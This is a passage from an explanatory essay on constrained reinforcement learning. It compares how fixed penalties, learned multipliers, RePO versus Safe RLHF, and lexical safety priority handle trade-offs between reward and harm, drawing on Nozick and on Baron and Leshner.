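| Learned multiplier, starting at 0 | Cost peaks at 1.32 | Cost peaks at 2 and stays there for 48 updates |
| Switching, fixed step size | 5 constraint steps per reward step, cost peaks at 1.02 | 50 constraint steps per reward step, cost peaks at 1.2 |

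The fixed weight is a price in the sense of the tool example. The agent incurs a penalty of 12 for taking the risky action, so it refuses when the reward is below 12 and always accepts when the reward is above 12. The exact penalty enforces the constraint only while its coefficient is above the shadow price, so under it the agent also takes the risky action once the reward exceeds 12.

With CPO, by contrast, multiplying the reward by ten changes neither the steps nor the policies, because the trust region fixes the length of a full step. Only the computed λ changes, becoming ten times as large. Offering more reward therefore doesn't lead to any more harm. PCPO, the projection method, also takes the same steps at both scales.

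The barrier also holds at any reward, but with less room for error. The slack at its stopping point shrinks from 0.01 to 0.001, and 0.001 is far too small to measure reliably from a modest number of runs.

With a learned multiplier, the limit stays at 1 and the algorithm still adjusts λ to enforce it, but λ now has to rise to 50. The cost can exceed the limit by at most 1, so with α = 1 this takes at least 50 updates. In the example it takes 53, and the agent takes the risky action every time from the sixth update until then. A larger reward therefore prolongs the violation, even though it doesn't change the policy the designer asked for.

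Stooke and colleagues ran this kind of test on a task in which a simulated point mass reaches goals, multiplying the rewards by 0.1, 1 and 10. Training differed greatly across the three scales, and at the largest, λ had not reached its full value by the end. When they rescaled the cost gradient to match the length of the reward gradient, the three learning curves became nearly identical.

As with P3O's rescaling, the right λ in the one-choice example is then 1 at either reward. The agent still trades at 5 or 50 units of reward per unit of cost, depending on the reward, because the scaling factor accounts for the difference. The size of a stored multiplier is therefore a poor guide to the price.

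A switching method that takes reward and constraint steps of equal length also passes the test unchanged. If the step size is fixed instead, each reward step now raises x by 0.1, and the agent needs 50 constraint steps to undo it. The average excess over the limit rises from 0.01 to 0.1. As with the learned multiplier, the larger reward makes the violations worse without changing the target.

The test supports the view that a multiplier for a fixed limit isn't a price at which the agent would breach that limit. But the test assumes that the limit stays fixed. A designer who sees λ rise from 5 to 50 may decide that the extra reward justifies loosening the limit. The designer is then using the multiplier as a price, even if the algorithm isn't. A designer without a learned multiplier could get the same information by training the agent under two slightly different limits and comparing the rewards.

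### Trades inside the limit

Multiplying every reward by the same number can't reveal trades between different uses of the allowance. Suppose a delivery robot works on two streets and can endanger people on each. It takes the risky action with probability x on the first street and y on the second. The reward is 10x + 8y, and the cost is 2x + 2y, with a limit of 1. The best policy is x = 0.5 and y = 0, because each unit of cost yields a reward of 5 on the first street and 4 on the second.

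If the reward rises tenfold on the second street only, the best policy becomes x = 0 and y = 0.5. The expected cost is still 1, but all the danger has moved to the people on the second street, because endangering them now earns more reward. Within the limit, the multiplier works as an ordinary price, since the agent takes a risk only if it earns at least λ in reward per unit of cost. Any method that finds the best policy makes this trade, whether or not it learns a multiplier.

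Nozick's account of rights is meant to exclude this kind of exchange. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* traces side constraints to the separateness of persons. A person can rationally accept a loss now to avoid a greater one later, since both fall within one life. But when one person bears the loss and another gets the benefit, the person who lost is not compensated. In Nozick's words, "no moral balancing act can take place among us".

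The robot's designer can prevent the shift by giving each street its own limit of 0.5. With the original rewards, the best policy is then x = y = 0.25. The reward falls from 5 to 4.5, and the two limits have multipliers of 5 and 4. The prices remain, but the agent can no longer offset more danger on one street with less on the other.

As in the industrial planning tasks, a single cost function lets the agent trade one kind of harm for another. If a scratch has a cost of 1 and a broken arm a cost of 10, the designer has set an exchange rate of ten scratches to one broken arm, even if the method has no multiplier. Separate limits help here too, but only for the harms the designer thinks to separate.

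Any limit above zero allows some harm, even if each person and each kind of harm has a separate limit. This may look like giving up the principle to someone who believes that no benefit can justify the harm. Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, found that people are often less strict in practice. They asked 50 students about 13 acts, such as cutting down an old-growth forest or building a water system with pipes that contain lead. On average, the students called 57% of the acts unacceptable however great the benefits. When an interviewer asked them to think of a benefit that might justify the act, they could do so in about half of these cases, but they withdrew only about a tenth of their original refusals.

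In later experiments, people were also less likely to treat a value as absolute when the harm was smaller or less probable. A low positive limit may therefore be closer to what many people want than a strict prohibition. But Baron and Leshner add that these values tend to concern acts rather than outcomes. People may refuse to destroy one forest to save several others, for example, and a limit on total harm doesn't capture that refusal.

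### A limit on every response

An expected cost also lets safe cases offset unsafe ones. In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this safety compensation and try to remove it from language model training.

The starting point is Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023. One model scores how helpful each response is, and another gives it a cost, which is above zero if the response is unsafe. The language model then learns to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average cost at or below zero, and a learned multiplier enforces this limit. If its responses to two prompts have costs of −10 and 5, the average is −2.5, so the language model meets the limit even though one of them is unsafe.

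Rectified policy optimization (RePO) replaces each cost C with max(C, 0) before averaging. The two costs become 0 and 5, so the average is 2.5 and the safe response no longer offsets the unsafe one. Since no cost is now negative, limiting the average to zero requires every response to have zero excess.

During training, RePO sorts each batch of responses into safe and unsafe. For safe responses, the update aims only to increase helpfulness. For unsafe responses, it combines helpfulness with λ times the cost, then divides by 1 + λ to keep the two groups on a similar scale. After each update, λ rises in proportion to the average of max(C, 0), up to a ceiling that the designer chooses. λ never falls.

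This λ is a learned multiplier as defined here, because the algorithm stores it and adjusts it by a separate rule, although Peng and colleagues describe it as a penalty and not a Lagrange multiplier. Because λ has a ceiling, a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty, as it could with the exact penalty in the one-choice example. RePO therefore removes one kind of trade but still puts a price on unsafe responses.

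The comparison with Safe RLHF used two small language models, Alpaca-7B and Llama 3.2-3B. The cost model judged whether the responses were safe, and GPT-4 gave a second opinion, mostly on other sets of prompts:

| Starting model | Training | Average cost | Safe, by the cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.2 | 44% | 24% | |
| | Safe RLHF | −12.5 | 91% | 51% | −0.7 |
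| | RePO | −13.9 | 96% | 72% | +1.0 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | None | 7.5 | 42% | 22% | |
| | Safe RLHF | −6.9 | 77% | 46% | −1.2 |
| | RePO | −12.4 | 91% | 69% | +0.2 |

A model can meet a limit on average cost and still produce many unsafe responses. In the Safe RLHF results with Llama, the average cost was almost 7 below the limit, yet 23% of the responses were unsafe. In another experiment, Peng and colleagues began with a model that met the limit on average while nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Training on the average cost made the model no safer, but RePO reduced the number of unsafe responses.

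RePO was both safer and more helpful than Safe RLHF on both models. The Llama comparison is cleaner, because for Alpaca the researchers used a Safe RLHF model that others had trained and released. They used the same cost model for training and evaluation, so GPT-4's less favourable figures, which rate more than a quarter of RePO's responses as unsafe, may be more realistic.

Peng and colleagues attribute the improvement to the rectified cost, since this is the main difference between the methods. But RePO's λ also never falls, whereas the multiplier in Safe RLHF falls whenever the average cost is below zero, so some of the improvement could come from a heavier penalty. Comparing RePO with Safe RLHF under a much stricter average limit would help separate the two effects.

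A limit on every run can greatly reduce reward when the agent has no safe way to earn it. In the one-choice example, each risky action has a cost of 2, so if no run may exceed a cost of 1, the agent must always choose the safe action and earn nothing. RePO avoided such a loss because a language model can usually find a response that is both safe and helpful.

### Lexical priority

A designer who wants no amount of reward to outweigh safety can rank safety above reward. The agent first minimizes expected cost, then uses reward only to choose among the policies that reach that minimum. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, developed learning algorithms for such rankings and proved that they converge to the best policy under the ranking.

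*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) shows that a preference of this kind violates continuity, an assumption of ordinary expected-utility theory. Suppose someone prefers a trip to staying at home, and prefers both to a fatal crash. Continuity implies that at some probability of a crash, the risky trip is exactly as good as staying at home. That probability implies a rate of exchange between the trip and the crash.

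Shakerinava and colleagues replace continuity with an axiom they call Safety First, which makes any chance of the crash, however small, worse than staying at home. The trip is better only when that chance is zero, so no probability of a crash makes the two options equally good. No single reward can represent such preferences over all possible risks. The agent needs two numbers, and it compares options on the second only when they tie on the first.

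In one example, an agent moves through a small grid in which some moves have a 10% chance of an unsafe outcome. From one starting point, it gives up a large reward to take a safer route. From another, both routes are equally safe, so it takes the one with more reward.

A lexical ranking fully passes the reward-scaling test. In the one-choice example, the agent chooses x = 0 whether the risky action earns 10 or 100. To imitate this ranking, a fixed weight would have to be larger when the reward is larger. Lexical priority also removes the need to randomize, because once the agent has ruled out every action that would raise the cost above its minimum, only an ordinary reward problem remains.

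Under this strict rule, the agent gives up 5 units of reward in the original example and 50 in the scaled one, which is all it could have earned within the limit in each case. Outside small examples, two policies rarely have exactly the same expected cost, so reward would almost never affect the choice. A self-driving car would stay parked if every trip carried even a tiny risk of a crash. Baron and Leshner raise the same difficulty about public spending, where a value that someone treats as infinite outweighs all others and people could almost never honour it in practice.

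Putting safety first does not make it a side constraint. An agent that minimizes total expected harm would still injure one person to prevent two similar injuries. Nozick calls this kind of view a "utilitarianism of rights." He also doubts that people give even their own rights lexical priority, since most would rather live in a good society where others sometimes violate their rights than alone on a desert island.

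One practical compromise is to let the agent exceed the minimum cost slightly to earn more reward. Shakerinava and colleagues mention an earlier algorithm that allows such slack in each objective. If the one-choice agent may exceed the minimum cost by 0.1, it chooses x = 0.05 and earns 0.5. The slack is then a cost limit of 0.1, and its shadow price is 5.
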